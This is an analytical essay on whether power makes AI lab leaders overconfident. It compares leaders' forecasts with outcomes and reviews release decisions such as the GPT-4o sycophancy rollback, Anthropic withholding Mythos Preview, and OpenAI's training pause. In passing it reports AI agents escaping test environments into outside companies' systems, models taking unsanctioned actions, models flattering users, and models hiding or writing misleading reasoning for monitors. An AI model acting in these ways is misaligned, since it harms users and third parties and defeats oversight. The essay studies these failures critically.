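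A count of successful flights also leaves out the damage that occurred on some of them. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on several earlier missions, and a seal failure destroyed Challenger. Feynman criticised NASA for treating those missions' survival as a reason to accept the damage. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the next.

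An AI lab that has released 24 models without a catastrophe is in a similar position. That record is almost as likely with a 1-in-100 risk per release as with a 1-in-100,000 risk. It may be even less useful than NASA's record, because each new model is usually more capable than the last, while the shuttle's basic design stayed much the same. The lab can learn more from its near misses, such as a safeguard that failed in testing or a dangerous behaviour that staff caught by luck.

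In the shuttle case, the people with more authority saw far less danger in the same machine, which fits the idea that power makes people optimistic. But Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or may have believed their own figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. The first would not be an error of judgement, and the second could affect any manager far from the technical work, however powerful he feels. Many managers at technical organisations were once engineers, so comparing their risk estimates from before and after promotion could help settle the question. If an engineer put the risk at 1 in 100, then at 1 in 100,000 after becoming a manager, with no new evidence about the rocket, the promotion of people who were already optimistic could not explain the change.

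## What AI lab leaders have forecast, and what happened

At NASA, managers and engineers estimated the same danger, and later shuttle losses showed whose estimates were closer. The record for AI lab leaders is less complete. They have predicted dates for AI capabilities, given fewer dates for safeguards, and made a few numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophe. When their capability forecasts have been wrong, the capabilities have come later than they expected, but outside experts have recently made large errors in the opposite direction.

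### Forecasts of capability

These six forecasts by lab leaders or their companies had deadlines in 2025 or 2026.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | None stated | Missed; Musk moved the date to 2026 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | None stated | Too vague to score |
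| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025 | A trial begins | Missed; new date is the end of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Share of code, but he did not say whose | Missed; Anthropic was above 90% in September 2026 |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI that works out new insights is likely | End of 2026 | None stated | Met |
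| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI's own definition | Met, by OpenAI's measurements |

Answering a question about jobs in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. According to Intelligibberish's unsigned scorecard, *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), he later put the AI-assisted share of code at Anthropic at 70–80%, while Google reported over 30% and Microsoft 20–30%. So the forecast fell slightly short at Anthropic and far short at Google and Microsoft.

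Claude made over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing that October. The forecast, made eighteen months earlier, was that reaching 90% would take three to six months, though Anthropic may have passed that level before September.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected over the previous three years, give or take a year or two. That is good forecasting for a broad trend, but an error of that size is large when planning safeguards. If a lab expects a dangerous capability in eighteen months and safeguards in twelve, and the capability comes a year early, it will arrive six months before the safeguards.

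Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, made the forecast that is easiest to check, because a clinical trial has either begun or it hasn't. Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year* (2025) quotes him as saying that Isomorphic would "hopefully" have drugs in trials by the end of 2025, and that this was the plan. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported that a year later he moved the date to the end of 2026. According to Quartz (2026), he also told Bloomberg that he had misspoken and had meant pre-clinical trials, which the company had begun. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described its programmes as heading towards clinical trials, so the second deadline looks tight.

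If Hassabis did misspeak, he chose the wrong words rather than misjudged the timing. But Kahneman and Tversky warned about dates that are both a hope and a plan, because planners tend to forecast what will happen if the plan works.

Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, told an interviewer in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, Fortune (2024) reported. Near the end of 2025, he was giving 2026 as the earliest date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). He made a bolder forecast in December 2024, when he put the probability that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%, as quoted in *Introducing LEAP* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI. That figure allows almost no chance that a war, a chip shortage or a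 research problem that takes longer than expected will delay AI past 2030. It would be hard to justify even if the forecast comes true, and it is the clearest example of overprecision among these leaders' statements.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a mixed record because of how he words his forecasts. In January 2025 he said only that the first agents "may" join the workforce that year, which is consistent with almost any outcome (VentureBeat, *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI superintelligence*, 2025). Five months later, his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) forecast that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out new insights. By almost any standard, that forecast came true. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems,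 which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's claim to have built an AI research intern is harder to judge from outside, because the company set the goal, defined it, measured it and announced the result. OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, coding agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. This doesn't contradict the claim, because OpenAI's definition includes human direction.

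### Forecasts of safeguards

Leaders have given fewer dates for safety work. The best known is from OpenAI, which in July 2023 gave a new Superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. The company thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI said it might not succeed, so the four-year deadline was an ambitious goal rather than a forecast.

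OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The episode is therefore a poor test of the planning fallacy, because nobody knows how far the team would have got with the resources it expected. It may be better evidence about priorities, since a chief executive who gives a date for safety work also controls whether the people doing it get what they need.

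The Superalignment plan was to build an automated researcher and use it as the main tool for solving alignment. OpenAI still wants to do this, and expects to have the researcher by March 2028, eight months after the date by which it had hoped to solve alignment.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave a frank account of where the problem stood 38 months into those 48. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do what it has been asked, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. He considers value alignment the more important in the long run, and thinks both of the main ways to train it have weaknesses:

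- Developers can reward a model for behaving well during training. This works in the average case, but it depends on the model generalising correctly from the situations it met in training.
- Developers can build on the human values a model absorbs from text. But if they then train it hard enough to reach difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to suit the goal.

Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends on checking the results. It has mainly relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI tries not to train this reasoning directly, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less dependable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating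 their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

Pachocki hopes to fix this, and reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than the model before it. But he expects capability jumps at least as large as recent ones in the next few years, and warns that alignment may not progress fast enough. He is therefore telling the public that the safety margin could be negative. His essay and OpenAI's post of the same day give a date for the automated researcher but none for adequate alignment or monitoring, so outsiders have no safety deadline against which to check the company's judgement.

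In an April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, able to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. That deadline has not passed. He also wrote that he would bet strongly that the field, on its current path, would produce something like a brain scan for advanced AI within five to ten years, and that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Those estimates put the scan three to nine years after that level of AI. The 2027 goal was an attempt to close this gap, which Amodei had already described in public.

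Pachocki's description of the field suggests there is far to go. He writes that researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model but cannot yet fully describe how the whole model works. He leads research at a competitor and may not know what Anthropic has achieved. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and does know, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

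One of Amodei's short-term forecasts about safeguards held up. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year, meaning they could help an unskilled person do work on biological weapons that would otherwise require a doctorate. He believed Anthropic knew how to release such a model safely by blocking a narrow range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic put its level-three safeguards in place that May, when it could not rule out that a new model had reached the threshold. But Amodei was forecasting nearly finished work on a narrow problem, which is much easier than forecasting a solution to alignment.

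### Probabilities of catastrophe

The published estimates do not show that lab leaders give lower probabilities of catastrophe than their staff, as would be expected if power makes people see less danger. Most of the estimates below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and the last comes from Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

| Person | Position | Probability | Event |
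|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Musk | Head of xAI | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Hubinger | Head of alignment science, Anthropic | Above 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| David Dalrymple | Programme director at a British research agency | 5–8% | Human extinction, with no further progress on alignment |

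Amodei's number is the highest, but his event is also the broadest. It has no deadline, and things could go really badly without everyone dying. If he thought a bad outcome had a 40% chance of being extinction, his probability of extinction would be 10%, about the same as Hubinger's minimum, so the two men may agree. Either way, Amodei is not publicly treating the danger as negligible while his safety staff worry about it.

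Some people outside lab leadership are also optimistic about alignment. In January 2026, Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction, which had been 40–50%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, quit his job because he thought current methods would be enough, according to Transformer. Leike, now at Anthropic, is more guarded. He thinks developers can improve safeguards step by step as models improve, but that they are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if someone builds it without more robust alignment. He gave no probability that this will happen.

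None of these figures tests the illusion of control, because they estimate the total risk from AI, whoever causes the disaster. A leader could put that total at 25% and still be sure that a competitor would be responsible. It would be better to ask each leader how likely their own company is to cause a disaster. Suppose five companies could each do so independently, and the total risk is 25%. Their individual risks would then average about 5.6%. If all five leaders put their own company's risk at 1%, the total would be only 4.9%, so an outsider could tell that at least some of them were wrong without knowing which.

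Unless a catastrophe happens, we will not learn whose estimate of the total risk is right. A century without catastrophe would be weak evidence, like the shuttle's 24 safe flights, and would only slightly favour an estimate of 5% over one of 25%.

### Leaders and outside forecasters

Outsiders have made forecasts with clearer terms, which give some idea of how predictable AI has been. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with over 300 experts, 1,400 members of the public, and 60 superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting tournaments.

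| Question | Median outside forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use, 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking problems, 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Longest software task a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
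| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem (LEAP experts) | 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

The outsiders' forecasts for 2025 were more accurate than the leaders'. The outsiders did well on benchmarks, while Amodei, Musk and Hassabis all expected milestones that were not reached that year. The outsiders' main error was on revenue, which ended the year at almost twice what they had forecast. Few of the 421 outsiders could be called sceptics, since half expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half predicted the benchmarks about as well as the rest, so expecting powerful AI soon does not seem to have impaired their judgement about the coming year.

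In 2026, AI progressed faster than experts had forecast. The research group METR measures how long a task takes a human expert and checks whether a model can do it. When LEAP opened its spring survey on 20 April, the longest task a model could do with 80% reliability took a person 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). That was 84% of the expected rise, with more than seven months left in the year.

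The mathematics forecast was further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and AI reached that milestone in roughly the first year. Events with a 6% chance do sometimes happen, but Altman had called new insights likely in 2026 and OpenAI's intern arrived on schedule, so the leaders were closer than the experts on the year's most striking developments.

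Even careful outsiders who expected fast progress underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that within weeks she found those about software much too conservative.

The largest disagreement, over when AGI will arrive, is unresolved. In the spring survey, the median LEAP expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it comes this century, and gave it a one-in-four chance of coming by 2039. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. If AGI arrives before the middle of 2038, a forecast of 2027 will have been closer than one of 2050. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts because LEAP's definition is demanding. The AI must beat nine in ten professionals at 90% of the useful tasks in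 every desk job, cost no more than five times as much as they do, and convince most of the panel.

Experts have also kept changing their dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. It also cites an older finding that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. The 2047 estimate was 24 years ahead, and so is LEAP's 2050. The experts may be right both times, but because the gap stayed the same, their estimates seem more likely to come from habit than from calculation.

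### Why the record is hard to score

Many of the terms used in these forecasts have no agreed meaning. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman announced in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity", a term for the point at which AI surpasses humans. Nobody can look up whether that is true. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. LEAP's definition sets a higher bar, so if OpenAI declared AGI in 2027 and LEAP did so in 2035, they could both be right. Even forecasts with clearer wording can be hard to judge. Cotra had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she explains that she decided in the summer that she had clearly been wrong, but then found the matter more ambiguous.

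Leaders also seldom give probabilities, and "may", "likely" and "hopefully" cannot be scored. The usual measure for a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The median outsider in Epoch AI's survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity in 2025, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The score is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or about 0.26, so on the questions closest to safety the outsiders did no better than if they had always answered 50%. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and most leaders have made even fewer forecasts that can be scored.

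Leaders look surer than they are when they are quoted without their caveats. LEAP's organisers quote a forecast from Amodei, for 2026 or 2027, that has no probability attached. Two months after making it, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two, three or maybe four years, that he was 70 or 80% confident, and that people might spend the next decade laughing at him. Intelligibberish counted his forecast about code as wrong partly because engineers had not become obsolete, but he had not predicted that they would by then. In the answer that included that forecast, he said he expected AI to make programmers more productive for as long as some of the work still needed a person.

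Critics can also be selective about which forecasts they cite. A calibrated leader who makes twenty forecasts with 80% confidence will get about four wrong, and a journalist who reports only those four will make the leader look overconfident. A company's publicist could mislead readers just as much by reporting only the other sixteen.

The outsiders' record also has problems. LEAP's organisers asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress by that year best matched reality. They first reported the answer, 23%, as the probability that experts gave to the scenario. Someone who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose it gives the same answer as someone who is only guessing, so the figure is not a probability of rapid progress. Readers pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the organisers corrected the error.

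### Whether the errors follow power

All three capability forecasts that clearly failed were too early. This is only weak evidence that leaders tend to predict too early, because a forecast that something will happen by a certain date can fail only by being too early. Finding errors in the other direction requires looking at what leaders did not expect. Altman told his interviewer that a decade ago he and his colleagues talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to live to see it. If he is right about where AI is now, that was a much bigger error than Amodei's about code. Leaders seem to predict near milestones about a year too early, but they have not always been too early about AI as a whole.

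Power isn't needed to explain the gap between leaders and outsiders either. In Buehler's study of a computer assignment, the students doing the work were too optimistic and the observers too pessimistic, though none of them had power over anyone. Lab leaders are in the same position as the students, while most LEAP experts are observers.

LEAP offers one hint that leadership matters. If leaders expected fast progress simply because they work in the industry, their employees should expect it too. The organisers compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with each other on every suitable question, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20, and since the comparisons overlap, 32 is not much more than that. Industry staff therefore forecast much like the other groups, while their leaders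 expect faster progress.

Power could explain this pattern, but so could other factors. People who expect fast progress may be the ones who found AI companies, chief executives may give early dates to attract investors, or they may have seen unreleased models that others have not. The last explanation became more plausible in 2026, when some of the experts' forecasts proved too slow. The industry group is also an imperfect proxy for lab staff, because only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

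Leaders have lately sounded less hopeful about safeguards, where an error would do the most harm. In 2023, OpenAI aimed to solve alignment by 2027, possibly before superintelligence arrived. By September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling in an essay for the whole industry to slow down. Pachocki has more power than almost anyone else at OpenAI, but his essay shows little sign of overconfidence about safety.

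## Release decisions at AI labs and the rival explanations

Lab leaders risk little by talking about danger, but delaying a model can lose their company sales, research time and its lead over competitors. Decisions to release or hold back a model are therefore better evidence of what leaders believe than essays and interviews are. If power makes leaders too hopeful or too sure, they should release models that people with less power would hold back. OpenAI may have done this in April 2025. In 2026, however, it paused some of its training, and Anthropic held back a model even though its safety policy did not require it to.

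### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Eight days later, OpenAI gave a fairly frank account of the launch in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease, then decided to launch. It did not say who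 made that decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began withdrawing the update the next day. It later described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over problems like this one, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

The users' approval should have counted for little. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic update and a good one could both have done well in the trial. The testers' unease was more informative. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault once testers feel uneasy is:

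(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25

With these invented figures, the unease raises the estimated chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. The update would still probably have been fine, but with 500 million users, a few more days of testing would have been justified.

OpenAI put too much trust in a measurement, which looks like overprecision, but the case doesn't clearly show that power was the cause. The testers were more doubtful than the people who approved the launch and presumably had less authority, but they had also spent more time with the model. A better comparison would be with a junior employee who had seen only the test results, and who might have been just as confident. Commercial incentives could also explain the decision, since OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and launched it because users liked the result.

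### Claude Mythos Preview

A year later, Anthropic made the opposite choice about a much more capable model. Early signs during the training of Claude Mythos Preview worried the company, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. Tests then showed that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it would offer Mythos Preview only to some organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

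In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argues that general access would have given attackers ways into essentially all the world's software, and notes that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws itself.

Anthropic held Mythos back even though it rated the overall risk of catastrophe from the model as low. Its safety policy was not the reason for the decision, so its leaders were more cautious than their own rules required. This counts against the power account, because leaders with an inflated sense of control should have trusted the company's monitoring to catch anyone who misused the model. But Anthropic's staff had already watched Mythos find real flaws, so they did not have to forecast whether it could, and optimism probably has more influence when the danger is still hypothetical.

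The decision also required Anthropic to give up less than it seems. The company lost sales, but it used Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding and data generation, so it kept the model's help with research. It later released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant blocks removed and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

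The public account of the decision is Anthropic's own, so it is unclear whether anyone inside the company argued for a wider release. The company admitted that using the model had revealed problems in its safety processes. A 24-hour review may have been too short for an unusually large jump in capability.

### Anthropic's new safety policy

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The online summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* lists the main changes. Anthropic no longer uses its AI Safety Levels to define capability thresholds. It puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on the overall risk, which it must explain in regular public reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes a determination after the tests and internal feedback.

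An overall judgement leaves more room for optimism than a threshold does. Suppose a disaster requires four things to happen: the model can help with an attack (50%), someone tries to use it for one (40%), the safeguards fail (50%) and the attack causes mass harm (20%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2%. If a hopeful leader puts each figure a fifth too low, the estimate becomes 0.4 × 0.32 × 0.4 × 0.16, or about 0.8%. Errors that look minor individually therefore lower the estimate by well over half.

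A good argument for the change, though, is that a yes-or-no answer hides any doubt behind it. Anthropic had already found it was relying more on subjective judgment to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

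Competition could also explain the new policy, since a company that fears falling behind has a reason to want flexible rules. The Mythos case doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's leaders made their most cautious decision for reasons outside the policy, so more optimistic leaders might have released the model without violating the policy.

### OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. The main events were:

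| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents doing things they are not allowed to do |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the breach |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that a different model, Astra, may have reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
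| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is at the Critical level |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

OpenAI described the May and June warnings in its own technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises. OpenAI conceded that some of these warnings could have led it to respond sooner.

The 27 June decision fits the power account badly, because on-call staff, not executives, judged that the evaluation could safely continue. They had the authority to stop a test, but their position otherwise had little in common with a chief executive's, so misplaced confidence can evidently occur well below the top of a company.

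OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to deploy for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never before paused any AI development because of safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

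The pause and the new safeguards were expensive. The extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Under the new procedure, staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

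By contrast, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its Preparedness Framework required it to, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had published the framework in December 2023, long before anyone knew what the company would have to give up to follow it. The Astra slowdown is therefore good evidence that a written rule can restrain a company, but weaker evidence about how OpenAI's leaders judged the danger in August 2026. The wider training pause is better evidence about the leaders, because OpenAI presented it as a choice.

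After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported that the company released the model two days later. OpenAI had planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity features to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first announcement about Astra. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause but argued that what matters is having "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not the length of the delay. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether 27 days was enough.

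The pause also resembles an experiment in which Fast's team gave powerful participants a reason to doubt their competence, and their overconfidence disappeared. The breach may have had a similar effect on OpenAI's executives. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". However, a leader with accurate beliefs would also become more careful after a serious failure. The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders responded to evidence, but not whether they had been overconfident before the breach.

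OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, although in May it still called the document the foundation of its approach. If the new version would have allowed Astra's release without a delay, commercial pressure would be an obvious possible explanation for the change. A stricter version would be evidence that the breach changed the leaders' minds for more than a few weeks.

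### Anthropic's decision not to pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that only two of them involved an OpenAI model. These counts don't show whose models were more dangerous, because the institute may have tested one company's models more than the other's.

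Anthropic was using an unreleased model, Model 2, heavily for coding and other internal work. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Two companies saw similar warning signs but reached different conclusions, and several explanations fit. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general stockholder vote, so if power makes leaders overconfident, they should be surer of their safeguards than a leader with a weaker position. But the same founders had held back Mythos in April. Money is another possible explanation, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Heath (2026) suggested in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a listed company when it announced its pause.

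Anthropic may also have been right. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's had used a connection left open by mistake, so the two failures may have called for different responses. A fairer test would give both companies' evidence to the same reviewers without telling them whose it was.

### What employees told Axios

By November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest models at all. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The sources said the models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it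 for the people monitoring them.

Some insiders believed researchers could fix these problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Anthropic cited a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputes that the strongest models are hard to control.

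Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. This is close to what the power account predicts. Other sources feared instead that executives would choose profits over safety, which they could do even if they understood the danger.

The article cannot show how common either view is. Worried employees have more reason to speak to a journalist than satisfied ones, and two dozen people would be about 0.5% of a workforce of 5,000. In September, Fortune (2026) also quoted the AI researcher Sam Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which is the opposite of what we would expect if power made people see less danger.

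Both accounts could be true. Senior researchers have more power than junior ones, but they also know more about the models, and what they know may worry them more than their power reassures them. Concern could then increase with seniority among researchers but be lower among executives, who spend less time with the models. A company could test this by anonymously asking everyone from new researchers to the chief executive to estimate the probability of the same event, and recording what evidence each person had seen.

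Leaders and employees have taken fairly similar positions, at least in public. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

### What each explanation predicts

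A leader with accurate beliefs can still make a risky decision, so the useful evidence about overconfidence is what the leader privately thinks and what would change the decision.

| Explanation | Leader's private view of the risk | What would lead to more caution |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Too low, or too certain | A more accurate estimate |
| Commercial incentives | May be accurate | Delay costs the company less, or harm costs it more |
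| Competition | May be high | Rivals slow down too |
| Strategic optimism | Worse than what investors hear | Depends on the private view |
| Private information | Lower than outsiders' view, and accurate | New evidence inside the company |

The selection explanation, that companies promote people who are already overconfident, predicts the same beliefs in leaders as the power explanation does. Release decisions therefore can't distinguish between the two.

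### Competition

A leader in a race may hurry while believing that hurrying is dangerous. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 10% risk of disaster, and releasing it after six months of safety work carries a 4% risk. If the company waits, there is a probability *r* that a rival will release an equally dangerous model first. To keep the example simple, assume that only the first release matters. The risk if the company waits is then:

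*r* × 10% + (1 − *r*) × 4%

With no rivals, waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. If *r* is 0.9, waiting only cuts it to 9.4%. A leader who fully accepts the 10% figure might decide that this reduction isn't worth losing the lead. A better risk estimate wouldn't change that decision, but an agreement that lowered *r* would.

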